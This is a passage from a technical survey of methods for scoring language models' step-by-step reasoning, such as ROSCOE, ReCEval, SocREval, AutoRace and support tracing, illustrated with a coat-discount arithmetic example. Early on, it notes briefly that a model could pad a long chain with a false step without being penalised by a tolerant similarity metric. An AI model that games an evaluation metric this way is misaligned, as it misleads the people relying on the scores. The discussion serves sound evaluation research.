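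An evaluator can also handle differences in how steps are grouped, either by splitting both chains into single claims before comparing them or by using a comparison that tolerates different levels of detail. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (Ju, Qin and colleagues, 2025) takes the second approach. A language model summarises each solution as a short list of steps, and a program matches each step in the shorter list to the closest step in the longer one. The average distance between matched steps measures how much the solutions differ. A more detailed version of the same argument therefore counts as nearly identical.

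This tolerance would be a problem in a grading method. Unmatched steps in the longer list do not affect the result, so a model could add a false step to a long chain without increasing its distance from a short reference. Ju and colleagues avoid this problem because they use the measure to pick varied training solutions, not to grade them.

Omitted steps are harder to deal with than regrouped ones. A chain that begins "the coat costs 60 after the discount" leaves out the 20 dollars. Readers may disagree about whether that is a gap, and alignment cannot settle this because it takes the reference author's level of detail as the standard.

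Alignment fails when a chain takes a different route, because its steps have no counterparts in the reference. Lowering the cut-off does not solve this either, as the ROUGE scores for the coat problem showed. A capable judge might recognise that a chain is valid even though its route is missing from the reference, but only by checking the reasoning itself.

Distance also does not show whether two chains differ in route or only in wording. Ju and colleagues tested this on 100 mathematics problems with several solutions each. Each method picked the two solutions it rated most different, and a separate judge decided whether they used different strategies. Comparing embeddings of the full texts succeeded for 40% of problems, only modestly better than the 27% for a random choice. Their own step-by-step measure reached 53%. Some problems may have had only one strategy among their solutions, so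 100% was probably out of reach.

An evaluator that correctly identifies a solution's strategy still has to check the steps, so Yang and colleagues labeled strategy and validity separately. In one geometry problem, Claude Opus 4.6 followed a strategy from the human set, but its area calculation became circular and contradicted itself. The solution's strategy label matched a reference, but its validity label was zero.

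### The share of valid chains that a score rejects

The number of routes matters less than how often a model uses each one. Suppose a model's valid chains for a problem take four routes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Assume that the score accepts every valid chain on a recorded route and rejects every chain on any other. Then

false rejection rate = 1 − total probability of the recorded routes

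| Routes recorded | Valid chains accepted | Valid chains rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Most common only | 50% | 50% |
| Two most common | 80% | 20% |
| Three most common | 95% | 5% |
| All four | 100% | 0% |

This is the best case, because it assumes that the references cover the model's favourite routes. The author of a reference usually doesn't know which those are. If the author happens to record the rarest route, the score rejects 95% of valid chains. If the author picks one at random with the same probabilities as the model, the chance that a valid chain shares the reference's route is

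0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365

The expected false rejection rate is then 63.5%. Imperfect matching within a route would raise it further.

False rejections distort a comparison of models more when they affect some models more than others. If models tend to take different routes, a single reference can reverse their ranking. Suppose model X reasons validly 70% of the time and always takes the reference route, while model Y reasons validly 90% of the time but takes another route in half of its valid chains. If the score accepts only valid chains that take the reference route, X gets 70% and Y gets 45%, which puts Y 25 points behind when it should be 20 points ahead.

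The reversal can also happen with a less even split. Y scores lower than X when less than 78% of Y's valid chains follow the reference (0.7 / 0.9), so it is enough for just over a fifth of them to take another route. False acceptances can widen the gap. If a third of X's flawed chains are close enough to the reference to pass, X's score rises to 80%.

Testing on more problems of the same kind would not correct the ranking. A larger sample reduces random error, but this error is systematic, so the two scores would converge on 70% and 45%. A new model that finds a better method than the reference could score below the model it replaces, and using the score as a training reward would discourage the better method.

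### How often this happens in practice

EntailmentBank provides one of the few direct estimates of how often a score rejects valid reasoning. On the easiest task, 58% of trees were correct by human rating and 35.6% by the automatic score. If every tree that matched its reference was valid, the score rejected (58 − 35.6) / 58, or about 39%, of the valid trees. Because this estimate is based on only 50 trees, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

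The task fixed which facts the models could use, so their reasoning chains differed almost entirely in how they combined those facts. A task that let models choose their own facts would probably produce more alternative chains.

Dalvi and colleagues also examined 50 trees that the automatic score had marked as imperfect, and found that about a quarter were valid. About half had missing or incorrect facts, and another fifth combined the right facts in invalid steps. Most of the low scores were therefore justified, which makes the mistaken ones hard to notice without reading the trees.

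Later work on evaluation turned this finding into a general objection. Prasad and colleagues wrote that reference-based evaluation depends heavily on which "gold" chains are chosen and what they cover, and that these chains may not be unique. In *SOCREVAL*, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) make the same point about human-written references. Both papers cite EntailmentBank for the claim that chains may not be unique, so they are not independent evidence of how common the problem is. Both teams also had a practical reason to give up references, since human-written chains are slow and expensive to produce.

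Newer evidence comes from STEPSTEM, whose experts recorded a second, substantially different solution for 72 of the 283 problems and a third for 14. When *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* scored the same model chain against each valid solution, the scores could differ substantially.

One STEPSTEM problem asks for the angular momentum of two masses rotating about a point. A solver can calculate each mass's contribution from its position and velocity and add them up, or build the inertia tensor, which describes how the masses are distributed, and multiply it by the angular velocity. GPT-5.4's chain was closest to the direct calculation and Gemini 3.1 Pro's to the tensor solution, and both reached the right answer. If the experts had recorded only the direct calculation, the evaluator would have compared Gemini's chain with steps that the tensor method doesn't need.

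The same thing happens when AI systems grade students. *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026) describes an AI grader that answered yes-or-no questions about engineering students' work. The questions followed the solution path taught in lectures. In the paper's breakdown of grading problems, 13.2% involved valid methods that the question writers had not anticipated. This figure does not show what fraction of all valid solutions the system rejected. *SketchJudge* (2026) reports a similar pattern for hand-drawn diagrams, where most models graded correct drawings less accurately when they differed from the reference.

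The reference may not cause all of these errors. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges and found that they sometimes rejected correct competition solutions with uncommon notation or non-standard derivations. Unusual work may simply be harder to judge, in which case removing the reference would fix only part of the problem.

Human marks can also penalise valid methods that are missing from the reference, which makes this error difficult to measure. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) categorises disagreements between AI judges and human experts, who marked students' mathematics with a strict rubric. The category for alternative methods missing from the reference includes cases where the judge correctly recognised a method as valid but the rubric did not support it. Treating the expert's mark as the truth would count these as mistakes by the judge.

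### When the reference is wrong

The reference chain can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, along with their answers, and graded AI systems on the final answers alone. At first, GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several problems. Follow-up with the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and in each case the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

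After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues also found that two questions did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one answer was defensible. They changed the grading key to allow for the choices they had seen.

Errors in references matter more as models improve. Suppose that 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, and that the model's wrong answers never match the key's wrong answers. If the model is wrong 40% of the time, the key marks it wrong on 43% of problems, and about 7% of those marks are mistaken. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the key marks it wrong on 6.9%, and about 71% of those marks are mistaken. So when a strong model disagrees with the key, the key can be more likely to be wrong than the model. Well-known tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, do contain such errors.

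A full reference chain has more places for an error than a final answer does. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a ten-step chain has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one error. An error in the reference can reward wrong reasoning as well as penalize valid reasoning. If a teacher put chain C on the answer sheet by mistake, every chain that repeated C's error would match it perfectly, while the correct chain A would lose marks.

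A judge will not necessarily notice that a reference solution is wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave language models false solutions to use when marking answers to school and university physics questions. The models' marks moved further from those of human markers, which suggests that the models partly deferred to the false solutions instead of checking the physics. The models still ranked the answers in much the same order, so the false solutions distorted the marks more than the ranking.

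### Objections

Some tasks, such as looking up a value in a table or converting miles to kilometres, have essentially one method, so the first premise fails for them. There is also evidence that models often stick to one strategy even on harder problems. Ju and colleagues examined 1,600 mathematics problems with at least ten model-written solutions each. An AI judge found that for 58% of the problems, all the solutions used essentially the same strategy.

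A single reference can work well for such tasks if it records the right strategy. But the 58% figure is based on what models wrote, and people may solve the same problems differently. The figure also depends on how strictly the judge distinguishes strategies. In the test on 100 problems from the same collection, another judge found two different strategies for at least 53, compared with about 42 expected from the first judge's figure.

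A problem may also have few recorded solutions because people didn't search widely for others. STEPSTEM has a second solution for only 1 of its 30 mathematics problems, while the competition problems averaged 2.7 human strategies. The problems are different, but the competition solutions also came from a large online community, while STEPSTEM's came from a small group of experts with some help from language models. Even when a problem has only one route, its steps can be ordered and grouped in different ways, and those differences alone caused many false rejections in EntailmentBank.

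Another objection is that the method is sometimes part of the task. A teacher may want students to practise a particular technique, and a hospital may require staff to check for an allergy before choosing a drug. In these cases, someone who gets the right result another way has failed to do what was asked, and a low score is justified.

This is a good reason to check the method, but the evaluator should check it separately from validity. If the coat problem told students to apply the discounts one at a time, chain B would break the instruction even though its reasoning was sound. A student who saw only a single low score would not know whether the method or the reasoning was at fault. The required method also needs to be in the source, because a model cannot be expected to follow a method that appears only on the answer sheet.

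A whole reference chain is usually too strict even when the method matters, because it includes choices that nobody meant to require. The hospital's rule may specify when staff check for allergies but not whether they record the patient's weight before or after. *SoK* (2026), which reviews the grading of written legal answers, proposes giving credit for method and form within each section of an answer, with separate paths for alternative solutions. This lets law examiners require proper method without prescribing a particular argument.

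The last objection is that a reference can specify the content of a solution without specifying its form. A good judge can ignore wording and layout and check only whether the chain establishes the same things. *SWE-Cycle* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that repair software, supports this. It compared a judge that saw the reference code with one that did not, using an automatic script to decide which submissions were correct. For code that implemented a repair, the false rejection rate was 0.3% with the reference and 0.2% without it. In one case, the judge without the reference penalised an unusual solution for a cosmetic problem in a test file, while the judge with the reference recognised that the repair was equivalent.

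This works for code because two programs can do the same job in different ways, and the judge can treat the job as the content. The script also limits what the result shows, since if it failed a valid repair, rejecting that repair would not count as a false rejection. In a reasoning chain, the intermediate claims are part of the content. Chain B's claim that the buyer pays 67.5% is missing from chain A, however the judge words the comparison. If the judge ignores intermediate claims and compares only the final conclusions, B passes, but so does D, because both end at 54. To accept B and reject D, the judge has to check whether 67.5% is right and whether 10% of 60 is 8, and chain A can help only with the second check.

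## Checking factuality, coherence and redundancy without a reference

Without chain A, an evaluator has only the problem statement and chain B itself to work with. It can compare each step with the problem statement, compare the steps with each other, and check whether each step adds anything. Golovneva and colleagues wrote formulas for all three in 2022 as part of ROSCOE, and Prasad and colleagues followed a year later with RECEVAL. These scores use models that are small and old by current standards, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but newer methods still make the same comparisons.

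### Comparing steps with the source

ROSCOE's main factuality scores use the same alignment as its reference-based scores, with the source in place of the reference chain. For a chain of N steps and a source of T sentences:

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → s)

Informativeness-Step = ½ × [(1/T) Σₜ r-align(sₜ → h) + (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → s)]

Golovneva and colleagues designed Faithfulness-Step to detect chains that misinterpret the problem or depart from it. Informativeness-Step also measures how well the chain covers the source, so a chain that omits the coupon would score lower.

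Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best matches for a chain's four steps in the source have cosines of 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The alignments are then 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and Faithfulness-Step is their mean, 0.75. If the best matches for the source's three sentences in the chain have cosines of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, their alignments average 0.73. Informativeness-Step is the mean of the two averages, 0.74. The 0.2 might belong to the question "What does the buyer pay?", which no step needs to repeat. If the problem mentioned the coat's colour, a chain that rightly ignored it would also get a lower score.

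ROSCOE's other factuality check uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that a step contradicts a source sentence:

Source contradiction score = 1 − maxᵢ maxⱼ p_contr(hᵢ, sⱼ)

The maximum covers every pair of a step and a source sentence, so one clear contradiction brings the score close to 0. The test should catch a step that misstates a date given in the source. But an invented detail passes if no source sentence contradicts it. The test also misses errors that a reader can see only by combining two sentences.

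### Contradictions between steps

ROSCOE applies the same test within the chain:

Self-Consistency = 1 − maxᵢ maxⱼ﹤ᵢ p_contr(hᵢ, hⱼ)

If the most contradictory pair of steps has a contradiction probability of 0.9, the score is 0.1, however well the other steps fit together.

This rule becomes harsher as chains get longer. A four-step chain has 6 pairs of steps, and a 40-step chain has 780. Suppose the entailment model wrongly labels 1% of consistent pairs as contradictions, independently of the others. The rule would then wrongly flag about 6% of sound four-step chains and nearly every sound 40-step chain. Reasoning models also correct themselves, for example by writing "10% of 80 is 8. Wait, the coupon applies to 60, so it is worth 6." The correction contradicts the mistake, and Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing step-by-step metrics are not designed for chains like this.

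A chain can be free of contradictions without being coherent. Deleting "80 minus 20 is 60" from chain A leaves a gap but creates no contradiction, so the Self-Consistency score doesn't fall. Prasad and colleagues excluded missing steps from their tests, partly because they are hard to evaluate without a reference.

ROSCOE also has a group of "language coherence" scores, but these measure fluency. The main one uses perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case GPT-2 Large. For a chain of M tokens:

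PPL = exp[−(1/M) Σ log p(token)]

The score is 1/PPL, where PPL is perplexity. If GPT-2 gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4 and the score is 0.25. A false statement in ordinary wording can score well, and a rare synonym can lower the score as much as an arithmetic error. In a 20-token chain, either one lowers the score by about 18% if it reduces a single token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01.

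### Repeated and unnecessary steps

ROSCOE detects repetition from the two most similar steps in a chain:

Repetition-Step = [1 − maxᵢ maxⱼ﹤ᵢ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / 2

A chain that copies one of its own steps scores 0, and a chain whose most similar steps have a cosine of 0 scores 0.5. Different steps that do the same kind of work can look like repetition. In chain A, "25% of 80 is 20" and "10% of 60 is 6" have the same sentence pattern, and if their cosine were 0.8, the chain would score 0.1, close to the score for a real copy. The score also misses steps that are new but unnecessary, such as "80 minus 54 is 26, so the buyer saves 26 dollars."

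*Valid ≠ Necessary* (2026) describes a more recent reference-free score meant to find both kinds of waste. It compares each step with the one before it, then measures the step's relevance to the problem, how much information it carries for its length, and how much it advances the reasoning. It labels relevant steps "merge" if they carry little information or make little progress, meaning that their content may be useful but should take fewer words. The threshold for progress falls along the chain because later steps usually add less.

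### How ReCEval checks correctness

Prasad and colleagues treat a chain as an informal proof, in which every step should follow from what is already known and help reach the answer. They score these two properties separately, as correctness and informativeness.

To check correctness, a program first splits each step into claims by looking for groups of subject, verb and object. The last claim is usually the conclusion and the others are its premises, but a claim that directly follows "because" or "since" counts as a premise. In "the reduced price is 60 and the coupon takes 10% of it, so the coupon is worth 6", the first two claims are premises and the third is the conclusion. An entailment model then gives two scores:

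Within-step correctness = p_entail(premises, conclusion)

Consistency with earlier steps = 1 − maxᵣ p_contr(r, conclusion)

Here r stands for each source sentence and each earlier conclusion in turn. The within-step score is stricter than ROSCOE's contradiction tests, because a conclusion that is merely compatible with its premises gets a low score. This catches many invented claims, but it can also give a low score to a sound step that leaves out an obvious premise. ReCEval therefore has a looser version, which measures how much more likely a language model is to produce the conclusion when it is given the premises.

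One of the paper's examples shows ReCEval's advantage over similarity scoring. In the original step, the Moon orbits the Earth because moons orbit planets and the Earth is a planet. Prasad and colleagues kept the premises but changed the conclusion to say that the Moon does not orbit the Earth. ROSCOE's similarity score fell only from 0.86 to 0.67, since the altered step was still about moons, planets and orbits, while ReCEval's score fell from 0.91 to 0.25.

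The method depends on splitting the steps correctly. On development data, the strict within-step score reached a Somers' D of 0.71 for invented claims when the program split the steps. When Prasad and colleagues took the claims from EntailmentBank's proof trees instead, the score reached 0.89.

### Measuring what a step adds

ReCEval measures informativeness with V-information, a version of information theory that accounts for what a model can work out. In ordinary information theory, a worked solution to the coat problem adds no information, because the problem already determines the answer. But a small language model may be unable to get from the problem to 54 without help, so the steps are informative for that model.

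The V stands for a family of models. The V-entropy H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprise at Y that any model in the family can achieve when it sees X. The V-information that X carries about Y is the reduction in surprise compared with seeing nothing:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

The pointwise version applies to a single pair x and y. Let g be a model trained to predict y from x, and g′ a model trained to predict y without it:

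PVI(x → y) = −log g′[∅](y) + log g[x](y)

ReCEval uses this to calculate the information that step sᵢ adds about the chain's answer â, given the earlier steps. The same model can play both roles, so the formula becomes a difference between two log-probabilities:

Information gain of sᵢ = log g[s₁…sᵢ](â) − log g[s₁…sᵢ₋₁](â)

Suppose the model's probability for 54 is 0.05 before chain A begins, then 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 after each of its four lines. The probability doubles each time, so with base-2 logarithms each line gains 1 bit. If the chain then adds that the buyer saves 26 dollars and the probability stays at 0.8, that line gains nothing. A line that double-checks the answer might also gain nothing, although many readers would value it.

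The gains in this example add up to 4 bits, but this total depends only on the first and last probabilities (0.05 and 0.8), so it cannot show whether the chain contains useless steps. ReCEval instead scores a chain by its lowest gain, and does the same with its correctness scores, on the principle that a chain is only as good as its worst step.

Even good chains can violate that principle. Only 73% of EntailmentBank's reference chains had a positive gain at every step, compared with 35% to 39% of chains to which Prasad and colleagues had added a repeated, paraphrased or irrelevant step. Rejecting any chain with a zero or negative gain would therefore exclude 27% of the reference chains and accept more than a third of the altered ones.

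Information gain uses the chain's own answer, right or wrong. In chain C, "10% of 80 is 8" makes 52 more likely, so the step counts as informative. A high score means the steps lead towards whatever the chain concludes. Using the correct answer instead would avoid rewarding steps that lead to a wrong one, but would also make the score reference-based. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* uses the correct answer. It cuts a chain short, makes the model answer at once, and finds the largest share of steps that can be removed from the end while the model still answers correctly. A redundancy of 0.8 means the first fifth of the chain was enough.

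ReCEval needs no reference to score a chain, but its T5-large model was trained on reference chains. When none are available for training, Prasad and colleagues recommend a larger general-purpose model. In their tests, LLaMA-7B without this training detected uninformative steps slightly better than a smaller model with it. Researchers still use information gain to find steps that add little. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that many steps from the model it studied had an information gain near zero or negative before training discouraged such steps.

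### ReCEval's results

Prasad and colleagues inserted errors into EntailmentBank chains and used human ratings of model-written chains for GSM8K word problems. The table gives Somers' D for ReCEval and for the best of the ROSCOE groups they tested.

| Data | Error or quality | ReCEval | ROSCOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Invented claim | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| EntailmentBank | Negated conclusion | 0.88 | 0.82 |
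| EntailmentBank | Steps in the wrong order | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| EntailmentBank | Irrelevant step | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| EntailmentBank | Paraphrased step | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| EntailmentBank | Exact repetition | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| GSM8K | Overall quality | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic error | 0.32 | 0.44 |

ReCEval did better on most errors, but not on exact repetition, which is easier to find by comparing steps directly. It was not designed for arithmetic errors, and Prasad and colleagues suggest using a calculator for those. Neither arithmetic figure in the table is statistically significant.

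On model-written chains, ReCEval orders 68% of pairs correctly for overall quality, a modest improvement over ROSCOE's 64%. The inserted errors were easier to find, partly because each altered chain contained only one error, while a model-written chain can contain several kinds at once.

Each ReCEval figure in the table is the best of several variants, so the table also makes the method look more capable than any one of its scores. The looser within-step score reached 0.89 for invented claims but only 0.14 for negated conclusions. The consistency score reached 0.88 for negated conclusions but 0.45 for invented claims. The strict within-step score did reasonably well on both, at 0.71 and 0.86. Someone who doesn't know which error to expect has to run several scores and decide how to combine them.

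### The coat problem without a reference

Chain B is sound, and chain C applies the coupon to the wrong price. The table shows the results expected from the formulas for these two chains, not measured scores.

| Check | Chain B | Chain C |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the source | Low for the first line, whose numbers are all new | High, because "10% of 80" reuses numbers from the problem |
| Contradiction with the source | None | None that is visible from one sentence at a time |
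| Contradiction between steps | None | None |
| Entailment within a step | Uncertain, because the first line leaves out the multiplication | Little to test, because each line is a single claim |
| Information gain | Positive towards 54 | Positive towards 52 |

None of the checks clearly favours B, and similarity to the source favours C. The problem mentions 80 and 10%, so C's mistaken line is on topic. B's first line uses 75%, 90% and 67.5%, which the solver has to work out. Without the reference chain, the evaluator no longer rejects B for differing from A, but a similarity score can still lead it to reject B for differing from the problem's wording.

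Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 56% for models built on large language models and 51% for older encoders of the kind ROSCOE used.

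This is only indirect evidence about reasoning chains, because choosing the number that meets a condition is harder than noticing that two numbers differ. ROSCOE's embedding model also had extra training on chains with inserted errors, which helped with one-step arithmetic problems. Even so, being sure that "10% of 60 is 8" is false requires doing the calculation, and measuring the angle between two embeddings doesn't perform that calculation.

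Entailment models have a similar weakness. In *EQUATE*, Ravichander, Naik and colleagues (2019) found that nine published models reasoned about quantities no better on average than a baseline that always guesses the most common label. ROSCOE and ReCEval used a newer model, but the problem wasn't limited to numbers. On commonsense questions, Lee and Hockenmaier found that an off-the-shelf entailment model was good at checking steps against supplied text but more than 10 points less accurate than prompted language models at judging whether steps followed logically.

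An evaluator can catch C's error only by combining two facts. According to the source, the coupon applies to the reduced price, and the chain's second line gives that price as 60. The coupon is therefore worth 10% of 60.

### Tracing each claim back to the source

A recent method checks combinations like this one. Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, look for a line of support from each claim back to the source. The source is segment S₁, and the steps are S₂, S₃ and so on. For each step, the method forms premise sets of one or two earlier segments. A language model then labels the relation between each set and the step:

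- Entailment: the premises establish the step.
- Implied: the premises make the step plausible but do not establish it.
- Neutral: the premises give too little support.
- Contradiction: the premises and the step cannot both be true.

The "implied" label covers reasoning like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a likely cause. A standard entailment model would usually label such a step neutral. Kohli and colleagues prompt a language model to use only the given premises and to ignore whether the full answer is correct. They use a general language model because they consider existing entailment models too unreliable for long, specialised reasoning.

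A program then discards the neutral relations and keeps an implied one only if its nearest premise is at most two segments back. It also removes redundant premise sets, and it treats contradictions as evidence against a step. Next, it works backwards from each step. A step may have several premise sets that could support it, and any one of them is enough (an OR choice). But every premise in the chosen set needs support of its own (an AND requirement). The search continues until every branch reaches the source or fails, and the step gets one of three labels:

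- Supported: at least one complete line of support reaches the source.
- Unsupported: premise sets for the step exist, but none leads all the way back.
- Orphan: the step has no usable premise set at all.

In chain D, no earlier segment establishes that 10% of 60 is 8, so a careful model would leave that line an orphan. The last line, "60 minus 8 is 54", fails for the same reason. Chain C is harder because its third line, "10% of 80 is 8", is true as arithmetic and uses numbers from the source. If the language model treats the line as arithmetic, it may label it as entailed, and the final 52 then follows from supported steps. If it treats the line as a claim about the coupon, it should find that the line contradicts the source and the second line, which leaves the final step without support. The search combines the labels reliably, but it cannot correct labels the model got wrong by misreading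 a line.

Labelling every premise set is also expensive for long chains. A four-step chain has 20 relations to label, while a 40-step chain has 11,480.

### Results in mathematics and medicine

Kohli and colleagues tested the method on 100 solutions to olympiad problems from the Hard2Verify benchmark, which have 916 labelled steps in total. They also built UroReason, which contains 40 real cases from paediatric urology. For each case, a small language model recommended the next clinical step and explained why. A senior and a junior physician labelled the 305 segments of these explanations. They marked 160 as correct, 74 as incorrect and 71 as uncertain, a label that covered vague, hedged and partly true statements. Kohli and colleagues counted both incorrect and uncertain segments as problematic in their tests.

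The direct-judging and support-tracing methods used the same four open-weight models. In direct judging, the models received the whole explanation and classified each segment as sound or unsound. In support tracing, they only labelled relations between segments.

In the medical cases, the direct judges passed 95% to 99% of the sound segments but caught only 4% to 23% of the problematic ones. Kohli and colleagues call the latter rate specificity rather than sensitivity because they treat soundness as the positive class.

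Their main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates:

Balanced F1 = 2 × (share of sound passed) × (share of flawed caught) / (sum of the two shares)

| Model | Medicine, direct judge | Medicine, support tracing | Mathematics, direct judge | Mathematics, support tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
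| Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

In medicine, support tracing raised balanced F1 for all four judge models. In mathematics, it helped the two weaker judges and slightly hurt the two stronger ones.

The improvement in medicine is less impressive than it looks. Support tracing caught 51% to 64% of the problematic segments but passed only 52% to 59% of the sound ones. A coin toss would get half of each right, for a balanced F1 of 0.50. Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, so it is much lower for an evaluator that does well on only one kind of segment. Most of the gain therefore comes from replacing a very lenient judge with a stricter evaluator.

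Across the four models in medicine, balanced accuracy averages 0.56 for direct judging and 0.57 for support tracing. In mathematics, the averages are 0.69 and 0.66. Support tracing therefore changed which errors the models made more than it reduced their number. A stricter instruction to the judges might have had a similar effect, but the study used one fixed judging prompt for each subject.

Two stronger commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached balanced F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.56 as direct judges in medicine, close to the best support-tracing result. Their balanced accuracy scores of 0.63 and 0.65 were higher than the best support-tracing result of 0.58.

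The method's labels do help show where reasoning breaks down. In medicine, 38% to 46% of segments were orphans and only 6% to 10% were unsupported. In mathematics, the two labels were about equally common. Kohli and colleagues conclude that mathematical errors tend to break a line of argument, while medical explanations tend to introduce claims without connecting them to the case. Part of the difference may come from background knowledge. A doctor can properly rely on facts that neither the case notes nor the explanation mentions, but the method finds no support for them.

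One case involved a boy with past testicular pain, a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. The model's explanation concluded that he needed no further imaging. The physicians disagreed because he needed a yearly ultrasound to track the growth of the testis. The method labelled the conclusion unsupported and traced it back to orphaned claims. But it also flagged two segments the physicians considered correct, including one that said an emergency was unlikely, and passed one they considered too vague.

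A step can also count as supported without being true, because, as Kohli and colleagues acknowledge, it may follow from a false early premise. Suppose a chain states that mild varicoceles never need follow-up, and the language model labels this as implied by the case notes. The recommendation to skip the ultrasound would then be supported at every step. An evaluator would need medical knowledge from outside the chain to catch the error.

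### Scoring the form of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, a paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, move further away from content and score the role that each sentence plays. A classifier gives each sentence one or more of eight labels, such as claim, evidence, qualifier or monitoring (the model commenting on its own progress). State validity, V, measures how well each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. Transition coherence, C, compares good transitions, such as evidence followed by a claim, with bad ones, such as monitoring followed by a qualifier:

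C = ½ × [(good − bad) / all transitions + 1]

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

Kim and Yang calculated average scores for seven models on 39 benchmarks. These averages correlated at 0.74 with answer accuracy, compared with 0.22 for perplexity. Much of this correlation could reflect difficulty, since models may show more hesitation and make more mistakes on harder questions. The correlation was also strong within each model, but that still compares easier benchmarks with harder ones. Within broad subject areas, correct answers scored only 0.04 to 0.07 higher on average than incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1.

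A score based on form cannot show whether a calculation is right. "10% of 60 is 6" and "10% of 60 is 8" play the same role in an argument, so chains A and D would probably get almost the same score. Kim and Yang acknowledge that fluent reasoning with a false premise or a miscalculation can score well, while a hesitant chain can score badly even if its answer is correct.

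## Using a judge, a step checker or a proof checker without a reference

Chains A and D differ only in their arithmetic, so an evaluator without a reference has to do the arithmetic to tell them apart. A language model can do this while reading the chain, either as a judge following a prompt or as a step checker trained to label individual steps. A proof checker instead applies fixed logical rules to a chain written in a formal language.

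### Judges that score from the problem alone

SocREval is an early judge of this kind. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 a problem, a chain and one example of a scored chain, and asked for a mark from 1 to 5. They then tried three additions to the prompt, named after parts of the Socratic method:

- Definition: the prompt tells the judge to consider both the explanation and the answer.
- Maieutics: the judge writes an analysis of the chain before giving a mark.
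- Dialectic: the judge writes its own solution first and takes it into account.

The table shows the Somers' D between the judge's marks and human ratings of 756 chains, most of them written by GPT-3. The human ratings also ran from 1 to 5, so the statistic here covers all pairs of chains that people rated differently. The chains come from GSM8K (word problems), e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), DROP (questions about a passage) and Cosmos QA (common sense).

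| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Definition | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Maieutics | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Dialectic | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| All three | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The full SocREval prompt cost about twice as much to run as the plain one. On GSM8K it matched the best of ROSCOE's reference-based scores (0.81), and rewording it changed the average very little. Most of the gain on GSM8K came from Dialectic, so it is unclear whether SocREval is really reference-free.

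A judge that writes its own solution still works without a reference by the definition used here, because nobody fixed that solution in advance. But nobody checked it, so it can mislead the judge as a faulty reference would. If the judge misread the coupon and wrote chain C as its own solution, it would probably mark down chains A and B and pass any chain that repeated C's mistake.

*New Evaluation, Library, and Analysis of Step-by-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that SocREval rejected many correct chains, and attributes this to problems that GPT-4 could not solve itself. SocREval also missed the mistakes in a chain for one arithmetic problem, where GPT-4, the judge, made the same mistakes in its own solution.

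AutoRace gives the judge a list of common mistakes instead of a reference solution. To build the list for a type of task, a language model first attempts problems with known answers, and a program keeps four chains that ended in a wrong answer. GPT-4 compares each of these with the reference chain for the same problem and identifies the mistake, then condenses the mistakes into general criteria. To score a new chain, GPT-4 checks its steps against these criteria. The criteria come from reference chains for other problems, so AutoRace needs no reference for the problem it is scoring.

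On six sets of human-labelled reasoning chains, AutoRace was right 86% of the time on average and SocREval 82%. Checking only the final answer scored 85%, one point below AutoRace, but it requires the correct answer, which AutoRace does not. AutoRace also caught 70% of the flawed chains that reached a correct answer, all of which an answer checker passes.

Both methods were designed for GPT-4. Many current judges are reasoning models, which analyse a chain at length before giving a verdict even if the prompt doesn't ask them to. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Hard2Verify* that more of this thinking made judges better at labelling steps, but that taking a majority vote over several short judgements from the same model hardly helped. A reasoning model may also solve the problem while it thinks, so leaving out the Dialectic instruction no longer ensures that the judge works without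 a solution of its own.

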